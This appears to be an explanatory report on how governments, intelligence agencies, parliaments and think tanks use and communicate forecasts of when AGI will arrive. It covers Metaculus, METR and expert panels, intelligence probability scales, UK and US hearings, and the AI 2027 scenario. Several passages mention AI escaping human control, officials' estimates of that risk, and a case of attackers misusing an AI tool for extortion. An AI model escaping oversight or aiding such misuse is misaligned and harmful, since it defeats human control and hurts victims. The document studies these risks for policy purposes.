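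The AI forecasters' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent. METR then asked what their forecasts would be if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The AI forecasters' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent.

METR concludes that such a test result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. That seems right, but nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. If 18 per cent is their forecast for when AI passes the test, their overall forecast of 8 per cent implies that they gave AI at most a 44 per cent chance of passing (0.08 ÷ 0.18). The AI forecasters hardly changed their forecasts, so they either already expected AI to pass or didn't think passing would make much difference. These figures are medians, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

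Neither the AI forecasters nor the superforecasters would have learned much from good results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. An expert consensus that AI could replace human researchers would have raised the AI forecasters' estimates above 50 per cent, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

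The two groups disagreed sharply about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the AI forecasters' were above 18 per cent. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold speed-up. Their written explanations show that they disagreed because the AI forecasters mostly took a threefold speed-up to mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to get in the way.

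A government shouldn't rely on the 20 and 8 per cent figures. METR calls the results only suggestive, and with eight people the median lies between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can shift it. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. It's also unclear whether anyone could score the forecast, because comparing models across such a large jump in ability would need a panel of experts that is only hypothetical.

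### Two Metaculus questions, two dates

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. Roughly 1,700 or more people have answered each of its two main questions on general AI, and the two forecasts are very different.

The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A single system has to meet four conditions:

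- It reliably passes a Turing test (a judge mistakes it for a person in conversation) of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs.
- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data.
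- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets stricter criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must average 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions.

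In late 2025, the median forecast was 10 November 2027 for the weak version of the question and June 2033 for the full version. The full version's requirement that a robot assemble a model Ferrari probably accounts for a good part of the five-and-a-half-year gap. A question with several conditions resolves only when the last one is met, and robots have improved more slowly than language models. The robotics requirement is not relevant to officials concerned with office jobs.

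The weak version has the opposite problem, because a model could do most of an analyst's work and still fail if its developer had trained it on too many old SAT exams. Neither question tests whether an employer would hire the system.

| Forecast | What must happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, all on a computer | November 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Harder tests, plus the model car | June 2033 |
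| Panel superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in every desk occupation, and most of the panel agrees | 2047, if by 2100 |
| Panel experts | The same | 2050, if by 2100 |

People could call all four of these "AGI forecasts", but their dates span more than 20 years. Some of the spread comes from who answered and when, but much of it must come from how the questions were worded.

The uncertainty within each question is also wide. The middle half of the probability for the full version ran from October 2028 to June 2045. Both Metaculus medians had also moved later by the end of 2025, the weak question's from December 2026 and the full version's by three years from April 2030.

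### What governments have done with forecasts

The US government helped to create this field. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which called its most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters". The questions were mostly about elections, conflicts and economies, usually within the next year or so, and few if any were about when future technologies would arrive. The superforecasters therefore earned their reputation on questions very different from when AGI will arrive.

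Britain set up an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Civil servants from many departments enter probabilities on questions of interest to intelligence analysts. The forecasts stay largely inside government, so the public can't tell how often the platform has covered AI or whether a minister has ever acted on one of its forecasts.

The American platform INFER was more open and dealt more directly with the subject. It grew out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project that broke large questions about technology and security into small measurable ones. The University of Maryland then ran it as INFER, and it later moved to RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Its forecasters have answered questions about AI. INFER was meant to inform policymakers, but that is weaker evidence that they used its forecasts than a decision citing one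 would be. There is no well-known case of an INFER forecast on AI changing a policy.

Official reports provide clearer evidence, but only that governments quote these forecasts. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) notes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI, and that some prediction platforms expected AGI "much sooner". It doesn't give the platforms' dates in its main text or base any policy on the comparison. The same paper calls quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and then presents scenarios. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues were more receptive to forecasting and used the institute's forecasts, but their report makes no recommendations, so the forecasts didn't lead to a decision there either.

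METR recommends building tests of month-long research projects, partly because its forecasters said the results would change their minds. A government could agree in advance to review its plans if AI passed such a test.

### How far to trust a forecast of AGI

Some critics think the forecasters know too little about AI, and the UK government's paper warns of "narrow expertise pools". Forecasters reply that building AI and predicting it are different skills, and that a panel can include people with either. On AGI, the institute's experts and superforecasters ended up only three years apart, which is mildly reassuring, although both groups may have read the same things. The superforecasters' general record is also a weaker reason to trust their AI forecasts, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated recent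 AI progress more than the experts did.

The British paper also criticises numerical forecasts because they may leave out regulation, organisational culture and public attitudes. This criticism is fair for trend lines but weaker for human judgment, because a good forecaster who expects new laws to slow AI down will lower her probability.

Slow updating is a more serious problem. A three-week survey can go out of date before it closes, as the time-horizon forecasts nearly did. People are also reluctant to change their forecasts. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. There was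 a great deal of news in those nine months, though the small changes may reflect sensible caution about a date 14 years away.

Letting AI do the forecasting is now a good option. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat them by 2028. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten Metaculus professionals ahead of the ten best bots by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which AI models update their estimates of catastrophic risks in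 close to real time.

A similar dashboard for AGI would solve the problem of speed, but a government would then be checking AI companies' claims with AI that some of those companies built. The models' track record also comes from conventional questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers do not yet know how well AI does on conditional questions, such as those in METR's pilot.

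Badly designed questions can spoil even a careful survey. In an early round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match for what had happened. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, which they were not. Someone who was sure that progress would be slow, but expected a tenth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 10 per cent for "rapid" while thinking it impossible. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after readers objected. It deserves credit for this, but an official who had already copied the original figures into a briefing would probably never have heard about the correction.

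The hardest problem is that long-range forecasts cannot be scored until it is too late for the scores to matter. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI is open until 2200. Prizes for distant forecasts are also a weak incentive, since £100 paid in 2050 is worth about £31 today at 5 per cent interest, enough to fund very little research. Scores on short-range questions are a doubtful substitute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AGI soon did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which looks back at a 2022 tournament, leaves open whether people who predict well over a few years also do so over longer periods.

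To get forecasts that can be checked sooner, forecasters have asked people to predict what a future panel will believe. But this rewards people for guessing their colleagues' opinions, and the whole panel can be wrong. It would be more useful to ask about events that should happen within a year or two if industry executives are right, such as AI beating researchers at month-long projects.

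## What intelligence agencies and legislatures have said

Intelligence analysts have for decades given governments probabilities on matters such as missile programmes and the risk of invasion, but they have published almost none about AGI. The researchers who brief legislatures mostly report that experts disagree. Politicians name dates more readily, often without citing a source.

### How analysts turn words into probabilities

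In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

American agencies now follow a directive that ties each phrase expressing likelihood to a range of probabilities. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick", which leaves gaps between its bands.

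| American phrase | Probability | Nearest British phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more |

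In March 2026, for example, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in a written statement that China "will likely" seek to prepare for an eventual peaceful reunification with Taiwan (Gabbard 2026). Under the directive, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that China will not do so.

Analysts state their confidence separately from the probability, as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their evidence is. An analyst can judge an event likely, meaning a 55 to 80 per cent chance, but have low confidence because the sources are thin. One good new source could then overturn the estimate.

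The choice of scale can change a decision. The labour ministry in the earlier example should set up its £1 billion fund if heavy job losses are more than 25 per cent likely. If American analysts called such losses "unlikely", the ministry wouldn't know what to do, because their band for that word runs from 20 to 45 per cent. If British analysts used the same word, the ministry should generally go ahead. A minister who only skimmed the summary might then not understand why the ministry was spending £1 billion on something its own analysts had called unlikely.

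"Could", "may" and "plausible" don't appear on either scale. Executives use these words about AGI, and so does the AI Security Institute (AISI).

### American intelligence on AGI

*Global Trends 2040* looks furthest ahead. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, published it in 2021. The report describes AGI as a system that may one day match or exceed a human's understanding and learning capacity. A chart shows machine intelligence rising from antilock brakes and spam filters towards AGI, on a time axis that runs to 2060. The caption reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

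The council was less cautious about other technologies. In the same chapter, it writes that governments "probably" will service satellites in orbit routinely by 2040, and that greater connectivity "almost certainly" will make people and institutions more vulnerable. It does not say whether AGI by 2040 is likely or unlikely. "Runaway AI" comes up once, in a list of low-probability disasters that also includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The council applies the low-probability label only to these disasters, not to AGI itself.

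*Global Trends* also carries less authority than its origin suggests. The National Intelligence Council says the report isn't the official, coordinated view of the intelligence agencies. CBS News reported at the time that the council produces the series every four years to set out "an array of possible futures", as the Government Office for Science does in Britain. The next edition was due in 2025, but Gabbard's office closed the unit that wrote the series and said the unit's draft fell short of professional standards. As a result, the most direct public statement by American intelligence on when AGI might arrive is still a caption in the previous edition, which is five years old.

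The Annual Threat Assessment is more recent and does represent the agencies' agreed view. In March 2026, Gabbard stressed to the House that she was presenting the agencies' assessments and not her own opinions (Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

AI has become steadily more prominent in US intelligence assessments. In 2024, the agencies wrote that AI was "moving into its industrial age", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They also warned that companies and governments were struggling to shape norms for such fast-spreading technologies, according to Taylor's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (2024). In 2025, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. By 2026, they were calling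 AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and reporting that armed forces had used it to influence targeting in recent conflicts.

None of this predicts when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 assessment, "almost certainly" means at least a 95 per cent chance that China has a strategy, not that the strategy will work. Gabbard's 2026 statement again gives 2030 as China's target, which the Chinese government set in 2017, before anyone had built a large language model capable enough to cause concern. About the technology itself, she told senators only that AI capabilities were "rapidly advancing" and that humans had to remain in control.

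Her statement is far more specific about missiles. The agencies expect the number that threaten the American homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Anyone with the right clearance can check that in 2035. The forecast includes a capability, a threshold and a date, three of the four things a checkable timeline claim needs.

There are good reasons for the difference. Analysts can count missile factories and watch test flights, and a government that wants 16,000 missiles has to build them one at a time. AGI has no agreed threshold and might come from a training method nobody has found yet. American intelligence agencies also mainly watch foreign countries, while the companies closest to AGI are mostly American. The agencies are well placed to judge how far behind a Chinese developer is, but assessing an American executive's predictions about his own company's models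 is largely outside their work.

Intelligence agencies may even depend on AI companies for evidence. Gabbard said that AI innovation "will likely" accelerate cyber threats, one of the few statements about AI in her testimony that uses a term from the probability scale. Her example was an August 2025 operation in which attackers used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case involving Anthropic's own model that the company had made public the same month. The example isn't independent evidence, though that doesn't make it less true.

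### Does silence mean the agencies are unworried?

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Ken Klippenstein (2026) quotes three passages on AI from the 2026 assessment and argues that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats. He points out that they mention neither superintelligence nor human extinction, and he finds their account more reasonable than those of AI companies or their critics.

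The agencies don't repeat the executives' claims, but little can be concluded from that omission. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes the assessment as covering the most critical threats over the coming year. Even if the agencies thought AGI had a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, it might not belong there. The short horizon can't be the whole explanation, though, because the missile forecast shows that the agencies sometimes look nine years ahead. The published text is also consistent with the agencies having looked into AGI and found it improbable, having lacked the evidence to judge, or never having been asked.

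Klippenstein also makes the agencies sound calmer than they are. Gabbard warned the Senate about machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The word "may" doesn't specify a probability, but she was describing more than a faster version of an old threat.

Some officials are more worried as individuals. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens put the risk of AI escaping human control at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half the respondents work or have worked for the Defense Department. Their answers are personal opinions, not agency estimates, and a count of "dozens" doesn't show what share of officials agree. An American analyst would have to call a 10 per cent chance "very unlikely", though it is also reasonable to find it alarming.

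Classified estimates of AGI may well exist, but officials haven't disclosed any. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has seven sections on AI, covering subjects such as targeting, the labelling of AI outputs and the risk of accidental escalation. None of the seven headings mentions AGI or a forecast of AI capabilities. However, Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 created a Pentagon steering committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including AGI, and to report in early 2027.

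### MI5's warning and the five-year window

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, has gone slightly further in public. In October 2025 its head, Sir Ken McCallum, said MI5 had to consider "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human control. He said he was wary of hype and wasn't forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper chamber, quotes the passage at length.

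McCallum gave no date or probability. He argued that a security service should prepare for a danger before it can say when the danger will come. GO-Science makes much the same argument for scenarios.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron used MI5's warning as the basis for a debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. In his speech, he feared that the country might have "a window of only, say, five years" to protect itself from superintelligence, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. The word "say" showed that he was guessing, but a listener who knew the debate was about MI5's warning could easily have thought the estimate came from MI5.

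### What research services tell members

The Library's briefing for that debate illustrates how such services handle timing. They work for members of every party and avoid taking sides. The briefing reports that experts agree AI could not yet undermine human control but disagree about "when, if ever" this would become a significant risk. It describes superintelligence as hypothetical and gives no dates for it from executives, forecasters or anyone else.

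The briefing also has fewer independent sources than its 45 or so footnotes suggest. Of the 18 notes in its background section, ten cite the *International AI Safety Report*, and others cite AISI and the Government Office for Science. These bodies help with each other's work, so a member who finds that the briefing agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* learns very little from the agreement.

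Leaving AGI out of an assessment can amount to taking a position on it. The House of Lords Library (2026) briefing for a June 2026 Lords debate on AI's effect on relationships and society never mentions AGI. Its forecasts for work come from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official economic forecaster, which expects AI to materially affect 40 per cent of the labour force over ten years. In most of the affected occupations, it expects AI to help workers rather than replace them. It also expects annual productivity growth to rise by up to 0.8 percentage points. Even with the full increase every year, workers would produce only about 8 per cent more per hour after ten years than they would have without it (1.008¹⁰ ≈ 1.08).

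Those figures are sensible for AI as a useful tool, but hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which GO-Science includes among its possibilities for 2029. A member who planned around the 8 per cent would therefore be assuming, without having seen either assumption stated, that AGI is more than ten years away or that it will matter surprisingly little.

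POST, Parliament's science office, published an AI glossary in January 2024 that includes AGI. It describes AGI as theoretical and otherwise defines it much as GO-Science's glossary does. The definition helps members follow the debate, but they can't use it to determine when AGI will exist.

The US Congress has a much larger research service, the Congressional Research Service (CRS). *Artificial Intelligence* (CRS, 2026) lists more than 70 of the service's reports, briefs and videos on AI as of 20 November 2026. Eight titles concern data centres, and others cover robocalls, campaign finance and the size of the armed forces. No title mentions AGI or when it might arrive. The closest is probably a brief that explains an executive order on controlling advanced AI. The list is a selection, and titles don't show everything a document covers, but a member of Congress who wanted to check an executive's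 "two years" prediction would find no obvious place to start.

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* warns members of Congress that models have shown hidden abilities that developers didn't anticipate and that emerge as the models grow. That is a reason to distrust any predicted date, early or late. The report doesn't examine whether these surprises have tended to come earlier or later than expected.

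### Asking ministers for a date

For some time, British ministers gave much the same reply to direct questions about AGI and superintelligence. In late November 2025, a member asked how the government was monitoring progress towards superintelligence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied on 3 December that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two weeks later, the department gave the same answer to a question about its assessment of the risks. In January, it used almost identical words when another member asked about safety mechanisms for AGI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

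The formula is accurate, but it would also have been accurate in 2016, and it will remain so until somebody builds AGI, possibly longer, since people disagree about the definition. It fits any state of the evidence, so members can't use it to tell whether the evidence has changed.

On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers whether they planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He opened by thanking ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support (Hansard (2026)). Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, used the definition of superintelligence from a Google DeepMind paper because he thought it was the best one (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026)). The paper ranks AI on five levels, from the equivalent of an unskilled person to a system that outperforms everyone.

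A campaign group supported the member who called for a ban, and an AI company supplied a definition to the debate. Neither fact discredits the speakers, who declared their sources. DeepMind's levels are also more precise than most official definitions. But the members' own library hadn't given them any dates, so those who want to question the industry's timeline have to find material elsewhere.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, didn't dispute that superintelligence might come soon. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports her argument that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI. A government could hold that view whether it expected superintelligence in three years or thirty, but the case for waiting to see what happens is much weaker if superintelligence is only three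 years away.

Asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive, the government said that some experts expected it by 2030 (Hansard). Lord Ranger of Northwood replied that most experts predicted AGI, which he also called "the singularity", between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". At another point in the exchange, superintelligence was said to be "expected" within a couple of years, without attributing this to "some experts" (Hansard).

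The government's answer is true but weak, because two experts would be enough to make it true. Lord Ranger's claim is stronger and harder to support. He may have been remembering the earliest dates in the older surveys that the British government quoted in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median was later, at 2050, and assumed that AGI arrives this century. The question was also about superintelligence, while the reply was about AGI. Members could have left believing either that superintelligence was four years away or that AGI was fifteen years away, and could have cited a colleague for either belief.

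### What committees concluded

A committee can do better than a debate because it has months to question people and has to agree on a text. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence for its February 2024 report on large language models.

The committee expected the technology to bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. It thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to commercial opportunities and nearer-term risks. It considered it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within the next decade.

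If the committee used "highly likely" as British analysts do, it meant 80 to 90 per cent, which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034. The officials' survey that made an alarming headline in 2026 gave roughly the same level of risk, although it concerned losing control of AI, which needn't kill anyone. The committee may also have chosen "highly likely" because it sounded right. It meant the finding to be reassuring, newspaper readers would have taken it that way, and no minister seems to have treated it as a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

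The committee's most useful evidence came from the government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, who told members that there were no agreed warning signs for catastrophic AI risk, unlike for a pandemic. The committee concluded that there was no cause for panic, but called the lack of agreed signs an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the new AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, the possible routes to catastrophe and the signs to watch for.

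The committee couldn't settle when AI would become dangerous, so it sensibly asked for measurements that would let a later committee do so. The Conservative government kept to its 2023 white paper, under which existing regulators handle AI. The institute, by then renamed AISI, published its first public trends report in December 2025, almost two years after the request. Its separate list of limitations includes signs of progress towards AGI, but rarely specifies how much progress would count.

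By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, acted as if the question of AGI's arrival were settled. In November 2024, the top of its 32 recommendations urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar.

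A crash programme makes sense only if AGI is achievable fairly soon and government money would bring it closer. The original Manhattan Project began after physicists had split the uranium atom and worked out that a bomb was possible. Nobody had an equivalent result for AGI in 2024. The commission could still defend its recommendation without a date, since losing a race to China might be so damaging that even a modest chance of AGI justified the spending. But it would need at least a rough estimate of that chance.

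More recent inquiries have also called witnesses with very different views of AI. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights invited Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. The chair asked both to help members "gaze into the future". The Business and Trade Committee began *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) in April by asking two British computer scientists, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, about the race to build the most advanced systems. By July, members were putting their concerns to three ministers.

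Two witnesses can usefully explain why they disagree, but they can't show how common each view is. If 950 of 1,000 experts held one opinion and 50 held the other, a committee that invited one from each side would see an even split.

### Is "experts disagree" good enough?

Critics complain that balance in official briefings often amounts to repeating both sides, and the Congressional Research Service's writing can read that way. Its *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that some analysts see a conflict between regulation and innovation while "other analysts" call this a false dichotomy, and it leaves the reader to work out who is right.

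Defenders reply that these services exist to inform decisions, which elected members should make because they answer to voters if the country prepares for the wrong future. The Lords Library serves both peers who want to ban superintelligence and peers who want Britain to build it. If its researchers adopted Amodei's date, or Lord Ranger's, peers who disagreed would stop trusting their work on other subjects.

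The defence justifies not telling members how to vote, but it doesn't justify withholding an estimate. A probability with a source and a definition is as neutral as an economic forecast. Intelligence analysts tell presidents that an event is likely and leave the response to them. The Library itself printed the budget office's figure of 40 per cent, and nobody thinks it took a side on AI by doing so.

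For the debate in January, the Library could have written that surveys and forecasting sites gave dates for AGI from the late 2020s to the second half of the century, and that much of the spread came from different definitions of the term. For a debate today, it could add that the experts on one large panel gave AGI about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. It could print the executives' dates beside these estimates and note what each executive means by AGI. The Library would have to use judgment in choosing which surveys to include, as it did when it cited one report in ten of its eighteen footnotes.

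Those numbers would at least give peers who disagree the same evidence to argue about. A peer who favoured a moratorium could argue that a one-in-five chance is far too high to ignore, while Lord Ranger could argue that small AI companies have more pressing problems.

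## Think tanks and outside researchers as a channel to officials

Politicians who want a more useful answer than "experts disagree" often turn to think tanks, campaign groups and independent researchers. These groups explain executives' claims in terms officials can use, and a few test those claims. They also supply governments with staff and write speeches and bills for politicians who lack the time or expertise to write their own.

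Outside groups' influence on officials is easiest to document when they help draft speeches and legislation. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax told the Lords that Britain might have five years to protect itself from superintelligence, and he thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI also drafted a bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, though bills of that kind rarely become law. In Washington, the advocacy group ARI says it helped keep a section on assessing the Pentagon's AI in the defence act that Congress passed in December 2025.

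Claims about AI timelines can change when other people explain them. Fortune (2026), reporting that more than 125 British lawmakers backed a ControlAI campaign, treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing and put it perhaps three years away. This applied one of the earliest dates for human-level AI to something far more powerful. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a talk in which Jim Mitre of RAND compared AGI to a team of geniuses working in tandem. Amodei had used a similar image in 2024, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Both images are easy for a general to understand, but neither gives a threshold that anyone could check.

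### AI 2027 and the case that arrival is close

Kokotajlo and colleagues opened *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, with the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The team tried to work out in detail how that might happen. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the finished draft and wrote it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

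In the story, a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. AI then takes over more and more of the work of improving AI, and advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

According to this argument, the process can start once AI is good at AI research, even if it is still bad at running hospitals or negotiating contracts. AI research happens mostly on computers, inside a few companies that badly want to automate it. Once AI can do that research, it can work on whatever it still does badly. Someone could therefore accept most of the complaints about today's models and still expect AGI soon.

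The step from faster coding to faster research is doubtful, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments and good judgment about which ones to run. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were still poor at that sort of judgment.

The team's median dates were later than 2027 from the start, and they have since moved them in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
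|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo); January 2029 (Halstead); January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Some time in 2027 (all the authors) |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The equivalent for research staff, a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to achieve.

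The August forecasts came with a simple model that anyone can rerun. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, look at "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's own estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. (His overall median was earlier because it also drew on other methods.)

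The least certain input is today's uplift. Anthropic's survey of its own employees gave an average of 4. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The automated coder arrives in September 2027 if an analyst uses the employees' average, and 20 months later, in May 2029, if the analyst uses METR's upper figure of 1.2.

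The November revision relies even more heavily on evidence about one company. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, there had been less than a 4 per cent chance of this under even their most aggressive model. They now also estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

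It is reasonable to change a forecast after a surprise that large. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. If the true figure is 1.3, AI's own share is about 1.2-fold, no more than Lifland and colleagues assumed for May in one version of their model. They checked their result against several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these rely on a chart Anthropic published or on self-reported speed-ups, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

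Senior politicians have read *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox count Vice President JD Vance among its readers, and in a May 2025 interview in Rome, on Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), he said he had read it, though that doesn't mean he accepted its dates. In January 2026 a peer cited the scenario in a House of Lords question about Britain's preparedness, but for its account of the risks rather than its dates. The team has since moved from prediction to proposals with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

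### Preparing without settling the date

RAND's AGI researchers mostly decline to argue about when AGI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible, that its pace was "uncertain and hotly debated", and that the government should plan for it anyway. He asked the senators what they would do if a company announced in the next few years a model equal to a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent.

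Mitre's five problems are a sudden decisive weapon, a slower shift in the balance of power, amateurs who can make dangerous weapons, AI that acts on its own, and instability as countries race for AGI. The last is the best reason to ignore the question of when AGI will arrive, because it hardly depends on AGI being near. Mitre points out that what governments believe about a rival's progress may matter as much as the technology. If Beijing wrongly concluded in 2027 that an American company was months from AGI, it would create a real crisis even if AGI were decades away.

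Others give the same advice for different reasons. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", so waiting for an announcement would be a poor plan. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy, and much of that would be useful however fast AI progresses. A workshop run by the Canadian think tank CIGI concluded in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), estimates varied widely, but several participants saw the shortening of expert forecasts as a reason to plan early.

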